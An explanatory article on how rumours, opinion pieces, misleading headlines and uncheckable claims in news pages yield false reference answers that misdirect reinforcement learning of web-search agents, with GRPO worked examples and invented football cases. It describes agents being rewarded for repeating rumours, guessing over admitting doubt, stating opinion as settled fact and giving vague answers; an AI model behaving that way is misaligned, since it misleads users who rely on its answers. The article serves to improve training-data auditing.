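# Unreliable web pages as a source of wrong rewards in agent training, and auditing them with a language model

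## How agents are trained on questions made from web pages

A web-search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine, opens pages and reads them, repeating this until it writes an answer. Developers improve these agents mainly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training then makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. This takes thousands of questions with known answers. Writing them by hand is slow, so developers have language models write them from web pages. A model reads a page, writes a question that the page answers, and stores the answer. An agent that later gives the same answer earns the reward.

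If a page contains a rumour, an opinion or a misleading headline, the stored answer may be false or not be based on any fact, and training then rewards the agent for reproducing it. One remedy is to have a language model read each page and discard the unsuitable ones before any questions are written.

Training agents on machine-written questions is common. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a right-or-wrong reward on synthetic multi-step questions as the typical set-up for search agents. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives the usual reason for keeping the answers short, which is that short answers are easy to check.

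MindWatcher, an agent from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, answers questions about images and text. In *MindWatcher*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and gave it tools for cropping images, identifying what is in them, searching the web, reading pages and running code. The agent is a year old and small by current standards, but it is a useful example because its developers screened their news articles with a language model and published the reward formula and grading instructions they used afterwards.

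Chen and colleagues describe their setting as "open-ended web interactions", meaning that the agent looks for the answer on the live web and gives it in its own words, with no list of options. The questions are still meant to have a single target answer. "Open-ended" has a different sense in work on long answers, such as Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, where the task is to explain something over several paragraphs and no single target exists. Chen and colleagues try to keep questions of that sort out of their training data because a partly right or overly broad answer is hard to grade.

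### From an article to a question

On 18 November 2025, sports sites reported that Detroit Pistons basketball player Cade Cunningham had renewed his endorsement contract with Nike. An article like this is a source document, the page from which a training question and its answer are made. MindWatcher's crawler collects the text, images and publication data of such articles from sports portals, and a simple filter drops articles that lack either body text or a relevant image. A language model, called the auditor, then selects which source documents to keep.

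A second language model then writes the question. It must replace relative dates with absolute ones ("this season" becomes "the 2025 season"), because a question about yesterday's match is out of date within a day. It must also make the question depend on the picture, for instance by referring to a player by shirt number. It may not write "according to the article", because the agent never receives the article.

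Chen and colleagues print a question about the Cunningham contract that has all these marks. It shows a man in a "DETROIT" shirt, never names him, and ties each of its five parts to 18 November 2025. Along with it goes the reference answer, the answer that the grading treats as correct and that papers often call the ground truth:

- he became the ninth active player in the men's and women's leagues (the NBA and WNBA) with a Nike signature shoe;
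- his own shoe should first appear in the 2026–27 season;
- six NBA players have such a contract;
- three WNBA players have one;
- the new contract runs for six years.

The second item is a forecast, which could turn out to be wrong. The question avoids this problem by asking what people expected on a given date, and that answer stays true even if the shoe comes out late.

Of the questions that MindWatcher answered on the live web, 1,639 came from a private image collection, 2,949 from news and 5,000 from open datasets that other teams had released. About 20,000 more ran offline. News therefore made up roughly 31 percent of the live-web questions and a tenth of the total. The private-image questions went through two rounds of checking that involved people, while the automated auditor checked the news questions.

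### A group of rollouts

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including all the searches and the final answer. In the rollout that Chen and colleagues print, MindWatcher cropped the photograph to the player, and the image search returned Cunningham's name with a confidence of 0.81. The agent then searched for the Nike renewal, took the contract length and the debut season from the results, ran another search for the WNBA figure, and gave a five-part answer: sixth, 2026–27, six, three, six years. Four parts match the reference answer. The other is wrong because the agent gave the count for the NBA alone, although the headline of one search result gave the total of nine.

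During training, the agent attempts each question several times. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, these attempts, or rollouts, use different queries, visit different pages and often reach different answers. *SlimSearcher* (2026) uses groups of eight rollouts per question, and *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from Amazon, uses sixteen. Live search is slow and costs money, so *REDSearcher* (2026) replaces it in early experiments with an offline imitation built from a copy of Wikipedia and saved search results, with distracting material deliberately left in.

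### The judge and the reward

A language model grades the agent's answers, because comparing them letter by letter would treat "NYC" and "New York City" as different answers. This LLM judge receives the question, the agent's answer and the reference answer, but not the source document or the pages that the agent read. MindWatcher's judge returns 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. *VSearcher* (2026), another agent for images and text, uses the same scheme.

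MindWatcher's grading instructions, written in Chinese, tell the judge to ignore wording, word order and level of detail, to convert units before comparing numbers, and to accept synonyms and translations. If the reference answer is definite and the agent replies "I don't know", the judge must mark the reply wrong. If the reference answer states that the question has no answer, the judge must mark the reply right if the agent refuses to answer or denies that the event took place, and wrong only if the agent invents facts based on the false premise.

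Together these rules reward an agent for expressing doubt only when the question writer had already recorded that there was nothing to find. A question drawn from a rumour normally has a definite reference answer, so an agent that reports "the sources disagree" gets 0, the same as for a wrong guess, while a guess has some chance of matching. The agent's instructions also discourage expressing doubt, because they require it never to refuse a question and to keep thinking and searching until it is confident of a result.

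The judge's verdict is the main term in the reward:

$$R = R_{acc} + 0.1\,R_{fmt} + 0.05\,R_{halluc}$$

Here $R_{acc}$ is the judge's score, either 0 or 1. The format term $R_{fmt}$ is 0.5 if the output follows the required layout. Otherwise it is −0.5, minus 0.01 for each unit of length of text outside the permitted sections. $R_{halluc}$ is a penalty of 0.2 for each tool call the agent issues without waiting for the result.

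After weighting, a tidy correct answer receives 1.05 and a tidy wrong one 0.05. A broken layout without stray text subtracts 0.1, a tenth of what correctness adds. Each unanswered tool call subtracts 0.01, so it would take a hundred to cancel one correct answer. Stray text would do the same only past a length of 900. The reward therefore depends almost entirely on whether the agent matched the reference answer.

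### From rewards to an update

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that model and uses the average of the group instead. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$, in a group with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

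$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage strengthens the behaviour in that rollout and a negative one weakens it. With eight rollouts that differ only in correctness, the values are:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

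(These figures use the population standard deviation, as Wang and colleagues write it. Some implementations use the sample version, which makes the values for a group of eight between 6 and 7 percent smaller.)

Rarer outcomes in a group have a larger effect on training. A lone success among failures counts for almost seven times as much as each success in a group where only one rollout failed, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this bias towards nearly unanimous groups among the method's known biases. In a fully unanimous group, every reward equals the mean, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When Chang and colleagues ran their starting model eight times on each candidate question, it always failed on 15.5 percent of them and always succeeded on 31.4 percent, and they discarded both sets.

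Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the size of the gap between rewards, so the accuracy term dominates only when the verdicts in a group differ, and the small terms alone determine the advantages when the verdicts agree. Suppose the judge marks all eight of MindWatcher's rollouts wrong, and one of them also has a broken layout. Seven rollouts get a reward of 0.05 and the one with the broken layout gets −0.05. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer gets among seven right ones.

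Chang and colleagues dropped the division for a related reason. Their judge gives partial credit and sometimes grades the same answer differently, and the division can amplify these small inconsistencies until they count as much as a real success. In a paired comparison, the run without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 percent on held-out questions at successive checks, while the run with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7 percent.

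The update works on tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. For each token in a rollout, GRPO divides its probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of these products. Changing the ratio beyond a set limit brings no further gain, which keeps each update small. The average leaves out text retrieved from the web, because the agent did not write it. MindWatcher averages within each step of thinking and tool use before averaging across steps, so that long steps do not outweigh short ones, but it uses the standard advantage.

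All the tokens the agent wrote in a rollout share that one number, including those of good searches in an attempt that ended in a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues measured how much of the required evidence agents had found, using eight rollouts on each of 320 questions. The median was 42 percent for rollouts that ended in a correct answer and 26 percent for those that did not. When a rollout fails, the standard method makes the searches that found evidence less likely, along with everything else the agent wrote.

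### Where error enters

A reward can be wrong because the reference answer is wrong or because the judge compares the agent's answer with it incorrectly. The pages the agent finds while searching can also cause errors, but these affect the agent's answer, not the grading.

Reference answers are less reliable than the automated checks on them suggest. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, built questions from clusters of news articles, limiting their searches to about a hundred reputable outlets. A language model wrote each question and answer, answered the question again from the same articles, and then checked the pair against the writing guidelines. A human reviewer still rejected about 15 percent of the pairs that had passed these checks, and a second reviewer went through 100 of the first reviewer's decisions and rejected 19 percent. Not all the rejected pairs had false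 answers, since the reviewers also rejected ambiguous questions. But they checked each pair only against its source article, so a pair that accurately repeated a false article would pass. A correct answer can also become wrong later. Chen and colleagues warn that search results may change between when a question is written and when it is used in training.

The judge can give the wrong score even when the reference answer is sound. In the Cunningham rollout, the answer has four parts right but says "sixth" where the reference has "ninth". That factual mismatch should get a 0, but the judge is also instructed to accept answers that agree in rough meaning, so a lenient judge could give it a 1.

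Judge models can also grade wrongly when the reference answer contradicts what they learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether thirteen judge models would still grade by the reference supplied. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. The accuracy of the newer GPT-5 fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent. The largest drop came from judges rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference.

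This stubbornness probably does little to stop the judge from rewarding answers based on false news. A false report usually offers a plausible answer to a question about recent events. The closest match in the experiments of Lee and colleagues is FreshQA, a set of questions that includes fast-changing facts, with plausible wrong answers as the references. Six of the seven judges in their main comparison followed the wrong references almost as closely as the right ones, losing two percentage points or less. GPT-4o lost 8.4.

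Suppose the article had the length of Cunningham's contract wrong, and the true figure was four years. The judge would give 0 to an agent that found the true figure and 1 to an agent that repeated the article. It would have followed its instructions both times, because its task is to compare two answers, not to find out which is true. A more accurate judge would only reproduce the article's error more reliably, so the error has to be dealt with before grading starts.

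An error in a page that the agent finds, however, need not corrupt the reward. In another of MindWatcher's printed rollouts, the agent is given a photograph of Mount Rushmore and asked which of the presidents carved there played a key part in the War of Independence, and in what year he wrote a letter authorising the first American espionage. The reference answer is George Washington, 1777. The agent opened a page about John Jay, who ran a committee against British spies in 1776, and its page-reading tool's summary presented Jay as the key figure. The agent answered Jay, 1776, although Jay is not on Mount Rushmore. The page may well be accurate about Jay, but it was the wrong page and the agent used it badly, so a reward of 0 would be the right training signal.

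An agent can search sensibly and still lose the reward because its search engine hasn't indexed the page it needs. When Chen and colleagues tried three search engines on questions about football and basketball, average accuracy ranged from 8.5 percent with Sogou to 34.8 percent with Quark.

Training suffers when the source document and the pages found in the search share the same error. The agent then reads the false claim, repeats it, matches the reference answer and is rewarded for believing what it read. This is plausible because a source document normally stays online after the question writer has used it, and other sites copy it. In the Cunningham rollout, one of the search results described the contract in nearly the same words as the question.

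## Rumour, opinion, clickbait and unverifiable claims

MindWatcher's developers screened their news articles because of three kinds of text common on the web: "subjective commentary, unverifiable rumors, and ambiguous 'clickbait' titles". *MindWatcher* warns of "incorrect optimization signals", meaning rewards that strengthen the wrong behaviour, but doesn't define the three kinds. Researchers who work on fact-checking and on news have defined them all, along with a fourth kind, claims too vague or too private for anyone to check.

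These texts damage reference answers in different ways. A reference answer may be:

- wrong;
- only one of several defensible answers;
- too vague for a judge to grade consistently;
- out of reach of any search.

A claim is verifiable if some accessible record could confirm or refute it. A reporter who gives a score as 3–1 when the match ended 1–0 has made a verifiable but false claim. An answer can therefore look usable for grading and still be false, and a true answer can be useless for grading if no accessible record could confirm it.

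An invented example shows how each fault arises. Tomas Reval is a striker who plays for the club Harwick Town in the 2024–25 season.

### Rumours

*Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017) defines a rumour as circulating information that is still unverified when someone posts it. "Unverified" means that no evidence supports it, or that no official body or other credible source, such as an eyewitness, has confirmed it. A rumour may turn out to be true, partly false or wholly false, or it may remain unresolved.

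Some researchers define "rumour" more narrowly. *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2018), for example, defines an "objective rumor" as information that has proved false. Zubiaga and colleagues regard such definitions as a mistake. The narrow definition would exclude most of PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours whose outcomes journalists labelled. *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads* (2017) reports that 159 of PHEME's 330 threads proved true, 68 proved false and 103 stayed unverified.

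An article of this kind might read:

> *Reval set for Port Lennox.* 14 January 2025. Harwick Town striker Tomas Reval has reportedly agreed a four-year contract with Port Lennox. Sources close to the player put the fee at €14 million. Neither club has commented.

The question generator drops "reportedly" and asks which club agreed a four-year contract with Reval in January 2025. The reference answer is "Port Lennox". If there was never an agreement, the reference answer is wrong.

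*FTR-18* (Caled and Silva, 2018) describes a collection of 3,045 news articles about 304 possible football transfers, or about ten per transfer. It gives the example of a report from 4 July 2018 that Real Madrid had agreed to pay €272 million for Kylian Mbappé. The club announced the same day that it had made no offer. The collected articles often cited one another and typically used wordings such as "according to reports" and "linked to". Some outlets put the rumour in the headline as a question.

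How often such an answer would be wrong depends on where the articles come from. The BBC's *January transfer window* reviewed almost 800 rumours that its gossip column had carried in the summer of 2016 and found that just over a third had ended in a transfer. Markus Schäfer and Christian Schäfer-Hock compared 2,132 articles from five German newspapers and magazines, published from 2010 to 2013, with the transfers that took place and found about two thirds correct, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Every Third Media Coverage of Transfers in the German Bundesliga Is Wrong*. The BBC column gathers gossip from dozens of outlets, which may explain part of the gap.

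Both counts measure whether the move happened, which is not quite what a rumour claims. The BBC notes that many of the stories were based on fact when reported, but the deals later fell through. If Reval had agreed terms with Port Lennox and then failed a medical examination, "Port Lennox" would be the right answer to a question about the agreement but the wrong answer to a question about which club he joined. Runsewe, Latifi and colleagues (2024) count deals that collapsed during negotiations as misinformation in *Machine Learning for Predicting Key Factors to Identify Misinformation*, so their label covers some stories that were accurate when reported.

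MindWatcher uses sports news partly because matches have definite results and partly because it considers sports statistics less exposed to opinion and fake news. That is reasonable for scores and rankings, but sports sites also publish transfer news, much of which describes moves that never happen.

### Opinions

A detailed definition of subjective text, written for news articles, comes from Antici, Galassi and colleagues (2023), in *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles*. A sentence is subjective if personal feelings, tastes or opinions shape its content. In practice the annotators look for five signs:

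- an explicit opinion of the author, including rhetorical questions and speculation that draws a conclusion;
- sarcasm or irony;
- a call for someone to act;
- demeaning language;
- a figure of speech that carries the author's view, such as "Messi was a king in Catalonia".

All other sentences count as objective. CheckThat!, a yearly competition in automated fact-checking, adopted these guidelines, and *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) shows that it still used them that year. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) explains that the competition separates the two classes because a fact-checking system can take an objective sentence as it stands, but someone must first remove the opinion from a subjective one.

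> *The heart of Harwick.* 1 March 2025. Nobody has done more for Harwick Town this season than Tomas Reval. Besides scoring eleven league goals, he opens up tired defences with his running.

The generator might turn this into a question about who Harwick Town's most important player was in the 2024–25 season, with "Tomas Reval" as the reference answer. Another columnist could make an equally good case for the goalkeeper, but an agent that gives that reasonable answer gets 0.

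The same article also contains a usable fact, since Reval's eleven goals are on record and a question about them would be sound. Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *AFaCTA*, found this mixture of fact and opinion throughout American political speeches, so they count a sentence as a factual claim if it explicitly presents a verifiable fact, even when opinion surrounds it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, a tool in which a language model rewrites mixed sentences to keep only the verifiable part.

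Superlatives are harder to classify as fact or opinion. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) treats "team X is the best team in FIFA 2023" as an opinion, but Ni and colleagues treat "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable, because a fact-checker could consult university rankings. Their test suits fact-checking, which looks for evidence for or against a given statement, but it is too loose for training questions. Two rankings can put different universities first, so a question about the best university has a single answer only if it names the ranking and the year.

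People also disagree about what counts as an opinion. Pairs of annotators who labelled the 1,049 sentences in Antici and colleagues' corpus had an agreement of 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Discussion raised it to 0.83. In an earlier pilot, annotators who saw the surrounding article agreed less (0.38) than those who saw each sentence alone (0.53), possibly because openly subjective sentences nearby made an ambiguous one look subjective too. An auditor reads the whole article, as the annotators who agreed less did.

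### Clickbait and unsupported headlines

"Clickbait" covers two defects, and only one of them usually spoils a reference answer. Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Spanish for "I saved you a click"), define clickbait as deliberately withholding information from a headline or teaser to make readers curious enough to click. By itself, neither sensational language nor misrepresenting the article counts. One of their examples is a November 2020 headline saying that a Real Madrid player had tested positive for coronavirus before a match against Inter. By then matches were going ahead despite positive tests, so the main news was which player would miss this one, and the headline left out the name.

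Such an omission does little harm if the article supplies what is missing, and the headline is then almost a ready-made question. Another example is a headline advertising the day's unofficial dollar price in Argentina, which the article gives as 145 pesos. The omission is harmful when the article never supplies the answer. Under a headline about whether coronavirus vaccination will be compulsory, one article reports only that Peru's president did not address the matter. A generator that wrote a definite answer would have to make it up.

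The other defect is a headline that the article does not support. *BaitWatcher* (2020) calls such headlines incongruent and notes that a reader can recognise clickbait from the headline alone but must compare the headline with the text to recognise incongruence. *Learning to Identify Ambiguous and Misleading News Headlines* (Wei and Wan, 2017) defines two overlapping categories. A headline is ambiguous if its meaning is unclear relative to the story, typically because it omits key information, and misleading if its meaning differs from that of the story.

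> *Reval out for the season.* 9 March 2025. Tomas Reval sprained an ankle in Saturday's 1–0 win over Dunmere. The club doctor expects the Harwick Town striker back in three weeks.

The generated question is how long Harwick Town expected to be without Reval after his injury on 8 March 2025. A reference answer based on the headline would be "the rest of the season", which is wrong and is corrected in the article itself.

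Misleading headlines seem to be common, at least under a strict standard. Wei and Wan had students label headlines from four large Chinese news sites. The students marked 645 of 2,924 headlines (22 percent) as ambiguous and, of the 2,608 on which they agreed, 843 (32 percent) as misleading. But the standard also covers mild exaggeration. "Asian carp has become the nightmare of America!" counts as misleading because the article describes only an overgrown fish population, and a generator is unlikely to draw a false answer from the word "nightmare". The share of headlines that would produce wrong reference answers must therefore be smaller than 32 percent. Still, the misleading headlines are more dangerous than the "ambiguous" titles that *MindWatcher* names.

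### Claims too vague or too private to check

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built *VERISCORE*, a tool that checks long machine-written texts against Google results. To decide which claims could be checked, they defined a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state and includes the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it in the real world. "All My Sons has key themes" is not verifiable because it doesn't name the themes. Ni and colleagues apply a similar test, asking whether a statement is specific enough to guide a search for evidence.

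Vagueness can also come from the wording. The instructions in *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) tell a language model to look for words whose reference is unclear and for sentences whose grammar allows two readings. If the context does not resolve the ambiguity, the model must discard the sentence, even if part of it is clear and verifiable.

A claim can be precise and still be impossible to check. Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) developed the categories in *Towards Automated Factchecking* with the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. They set aside "personal experience", meaning claims that public information cannot settle, such as "I can't save for a deposit" and "I woke up at 7am today". Antici and colleagues would count many such statements as objective even though they cannot be verified, because they treat writers as the most reliable source on their own feelings.

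> *Marant finds her feet.* 2 December 2024. The players say training has improved considerably since Ilse Marant took over as Harwick Town coach in November. Marant admits to nerves. She lay awake until four on the night before her first match.

This article can produce two faulty questions. One asks how training at the club changed after Marant took over, with the reference answer "It improved considerably". Suppose an agent replies that sessions became shorter and more intense. The reference answer is so vague that a judge could accept this reply as a description of the improvement or reject it as a different claim, and might not decide the same way twice.

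The other question asks how late Marant lay awake before her first match. The answer, "four in the morning", is easy to grade, but it appears only in this interview. A search can find it only if the agent's search engine has indexed the interview. The agent can then match the reference answer, but neither it nor anyone else can check whether that answer is true.

Searches can also fail to find ordinary public facts. *MindWatcher* notes that search engines are slow to index little-visited pages on niche subjects, and the text of such a page doesn't show that it may be missing from search results.

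Song and colleagues measured how often a search settles claims that look checkable. Annotators compared 320 claims that had passed the tool's filter for verifiability with up to ten search results each. The results supported 55 percent of the claims and contradicted 2.8 percent. The rest were unresolved. For 40 percent, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim, and for 2.2 percent, the results conflicted. One unresolved claim was that a systematic review on nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, but it did not identify the review. The 40 percent probably overstates the problem for news questions, because the claims came from answers written by language models and the evidence consisted of titles and short extracts, whereas an agent can open the pages and search again.

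### Falsehoods, outdated facts and predictions

Rumour, opinion, clickbait and unverifiable claims differ from plain falsehoods, outdated facts and predictions in what could have settled the claim when the article appeared. One article can contain several of these at once.

| Statement | Kind | What could settle it on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Harwick beat Dunmere 3–1 (the score was 1–0) | Plain falsehood | The official result |
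| Reval has eight league goals (true in January, but he now has eleven) | Outdated fact | The scoring record for the stated date |
| Harwick will finish in the top half | Prediction | Nothing, until the season ends |
| Reval has reportedly agreed terms with Port Lennox | Rumour | Confirmation from the clubs or the player, who already know |
| Reval is Harwick's most important player | Opinion | Nothing, because the evidence supports more than one answer |
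| Reval is out for the season (headline only) | Unsupported headline | The text of the article |
| Training has improved considerably | Vague claim | Nothing, until someone states what improved |
| Marant lay awake until four | Private claim | Nothing public, because only Marant knows |

An outdated fact is the easiest of these to repair, because a question that names the date has a stable answer. Unlike a rumour, a prediction is about an outcome that nobody knows yet. Transfer stories often combine the two. For example, "Reval set for Port Lennox" claims that an agreement exists and also predicts a move. Caled and Silva label a rumoured move true only if it goes through before the transfer window closes, so they check the prediction but not whether there was ever an agreement.

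Plain falsehoods are the hardest to notice. Rumours and opinions usually have telltale wording, such as "reportedly" or "nobody has done more", but a wrong score is worded just like a right one, so a model that looks only at the article's text can't tell them apart.

### Hard cases

Many articles mix sound and unsound claims, and whether a question is faulty depends on which claim the generator picks and how it words the question.

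**A rumour that proves true.** Suppose Reval did join Port Lennox on 20 January. The article of 14 January is still a rumour by the definition of Zubiaga and colleagues, which depends on its status when it appeared. But the reference answer "Port Lennox" is correct, and the rewards based on it are sound. The answer to a question about the €14 million fee would still depend on unnamed sources. Waiting until the transfer window closes shows where the player went. An earlier denial does not rule out a move, since Schäfer and Schäfer-Hock found that many transfers went ahead after players, advisers or managers had clearly denied them.

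**An accurate report of someone's opinion.** After the Dunmere match, Marant calls the referee the worst she has ever seen. Antici and colleagues count a sentence reporting this as objective, because the opinion is not the writer's. A question asking which referee Marant described this way on 8 March 2025 has one answer, which a recording of the interview could confirm. If the generator leaves Marant out and asks who the worst referee in the league is, several answers are defensible again.

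The risk is greater when the opinion is the journalist's own. MindWatcher's question generator is not allowed to write "according to the article", the obvious attribution, so it would have to name the columnist or the newspaper. Under the rule about attributed statements, "Sources close to the player say he has agreed terms" would probably count as objective, because it reports someone else's claim. A filter that removes only subjective text could therefore let most rumours through.

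The report of Reval's injury is accurate apart from its misleading headline. A generator that reads only the body would store "three weeks" and produce a good question. Discarding the page avoids the headline's error but also loses that question.

**A prediction inside a match report.** Marant also tells reporters that Harwick will finish in the top half. The score in the report is still a sound basis for a question, but the forecast is sound only for a question about what Marant predicted on that date, just as the question about Cade Cunningham's shoe was about what people expected in November 2025. If the question were about where Harwick finished, the stored answer would be a guess. Researchers label such sentences differently. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues class a statement that a research institute expects school funding to fall by 5 percent as a prediction. The same statement would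 count as objective under the guidelines of Antici and colleagues, because the view belongs to a third party. A generator needs information on both whose claim it is and whether the event has happened yet.

### Which texts misdirect training and which waste it

*MindWatcher*'s phrase "incorrect optimization signals" describes some of these texts better than others. This ranking is based on how the rewards work, not on an experiment that trained agents on each kind of text separately.

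False rumours do the most damage, because copies on other sites lead the agent to the wrong answer, while corrections may be scarce. Zubiaga and colleagues cite a study of three rumours about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which tweets supporting the false story outnumbered tweets debunking it by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1. After a 2010 earthquake in Chile, the ratio was about 1 to 1. When copies outnumber corrections, an agent that searches further and finds a denial loses the reward.

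Training on many questions whose reference answers come from false headlines would also discourage an agent from opening pages. MindWatcher's search tool returns a title and a short abstract for each result, and the agent needs a separate tool to read the page. An agent that stops at the list of results can score 1 on such a question, while one that opens the article and reads "three weeks" scores 0.

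Opinions mostly add noise. Whether a rollout matches the reference answer depends on which commentator the agent happened to read, and these accidents partly cancel out across many questions. But a guess earns more reward than an admission that opinion is divided. This bias does not cancel out, and it teaches the agent to present matters of taste as settled fact.

Vague and unreachable answers mainly waste searches and computing time. If the judge accepts every reply to a vague question, or if every rollout fails to find a private fact, the accuracy rewards in the group are all equal and the agent learns nothing about answering correctly. Both kinds can also reinforce bad habits. When the reference answer is "It improved considerably", "Things got better" is a safer match than a specific and accurate description, so the agent can be rewarded for being vague. An agent that guesses a plausible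 hour for Marant's sleepless night will occasionally be right, and because GRPO weights a lone success so heavily, one lucky guess strengthens guessing far more than one failure weakens it.

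## What a wrong reference answer does to training

The Port Lennox rumour shows how one false reference answer changes an update. Suppose the rumour was false and Tomas Reval stayed at Harwick Town. From the headline "Reval set for Port Lennox", the question generator produces a question about which club he played for in February 2025 and stores "Port Lennox" as the reference answer. The agent attempts the question in eight rollouts. In five, it finds a February match report or a squad list and answers "Harwick Town". In two, it finds copies of the rumour and answers "Port Lennox". In the last, it runs out of searches and gives up.

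The judge gives a reward of 1 to the two rollouts that repeat the rumour and 0 to the other six. The average reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. The table shows the resulting advantages next to those the same rollouts would get with a correct reference answer.

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage if the reference answer is "Port Lennox" | Advantage if it is "Harwick Town" |
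|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick Town (true) | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| Port Lennox (rumour) | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| None | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

With the false reference answer, training makes everything the agent wrote in the two rumour rollouts more likely, including the queries that led to gossip pages. The five rollouts in which the agent found the true answer become less likely, including the step of opening a squad list. The rollout in which the agent gave up gets the same −0.58 as those five.

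The false reference answer reinforces the rumour about as strongly as the true one would have reinforced the correct answer. The positive advantages add up to 3.46 with the false reference answer and 3.87 with the true one. Because GRPO gives larger advantages to rarer successes, each answer that repeats the rumour receives more than twice the advantage that each true answer would have received.

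The penalty for a truthful rollout grows as truthful rollouts become rarer. If seven of the eight rollouts repeat the rumour the next time the agent meets the question, the one truthful rollout gets an advantage of −2.65. Not dividing by the standard deviation, as Chang and colleagues do, shrinks the advantages in the original group to +0.75 and −0.25 but does not change their signs.

If none of the eight rollouts repeats the rumour, all the rewards are 0, so the rollouts are wasted but the accuracy reward does not teach the agent the rumour. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a false reference answer "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it cannot. They studied mathematics, where this depends only on the model. A search agent can also pick up a false answer from a page it reads, so a rumour the model would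 never have invented becomes active once enough sites copy it.

Choosing questions by difficulty does not remove active false answers and may favour them. Chang and colleagues kept only the questions that their starting model got right in one to three of eight rollouts. The Reval question would pass this filter, because two rollouts count as correct. With the right reference answer, five would count, and the filter would discard the question as too easy. The filter removes inactive false answers, which score zero out of eight, but those do the least harm.

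There is some evidence that hard questions contain more errors. Earlier work on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, found that the examples a model struggles to learn are often mislabelled. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports the same pattern in the rewards for software tasks.

### When errors slow training and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether reward errors only slow training down or can turn it around. Their answer rests on two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that earn the reward, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that earn it. The difference is

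$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect judge has a J of 1, a judge that tosses a coin has a J of 0, and a judge that rewards every wrong answer and no right answers has a J of −1.

In the Reval group, none of the five right answers earns the reward, so the true-positive rate is 0. Two of the other three rollouts earn it (giving up counts as a wrong answer), so the false-positive rate is 0.67. J is therefore −0.67.

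Under GRPO, the average advantage of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones equals $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, the right answers average −0.58 and the other three rollouts average +0.96. The difference is −1.54, which equals $J/\sigma$ with $J$ = −0.67 and $\sigma$ = 0.433.

From this gap Rad and colleagues derive how the agent's behaviour changes over time. Let $p$ be the probability that it answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of the theory, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

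$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Since $\eta$, $\sigma$ and the squared term are all positive, the sign of J alone sets the direction:

- If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer and accuracy rises. Errors in the reward only cost time. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.
- If J is 0, the rewards carry no information about which answers are right, and accuracy drifts without direction.
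- If J is below 0, wrong answers spread until they have displaced the right ones.

Many training set-ups also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In the theory, this penalty keeps wrong answers from completely replacing right ones, but if J is negative, wrong answers still become more common than they were at the start.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that solved 12.8 percent of the test problems before training. A program checked each solution, and the researchers flipped its verdicts at random, at rates chosen to give a particular J. After 1,410 training steps, the model solved 20.8 percent with correct verdicts, 18.6 percent at J = 0.7, 13.4 percent at J = 0 and 0.16 percent at J = −0.1. The drop at J = −0.1 may have been so large because the training software also gave 0 to any solution that ran too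 long, which would have made the true J even lower.

The kind of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0 percent when the checker only rejected right solutions and 14.6 percent when it only accepted wrong ones. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up, as the theory predicts.

When the reference answer is false, a judge that compares answers correctly rejects every right answer. The true-positive rate is then 0, and J equals minus the share of wrong answers that match the reference, so it can't rise above 0. J falls from −0.67 towards −1 as training makes the rumour the agent's usual wrong answer. In theory, more training on that question alone won't correct the agent.

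### Sound and faulty questions in one training set

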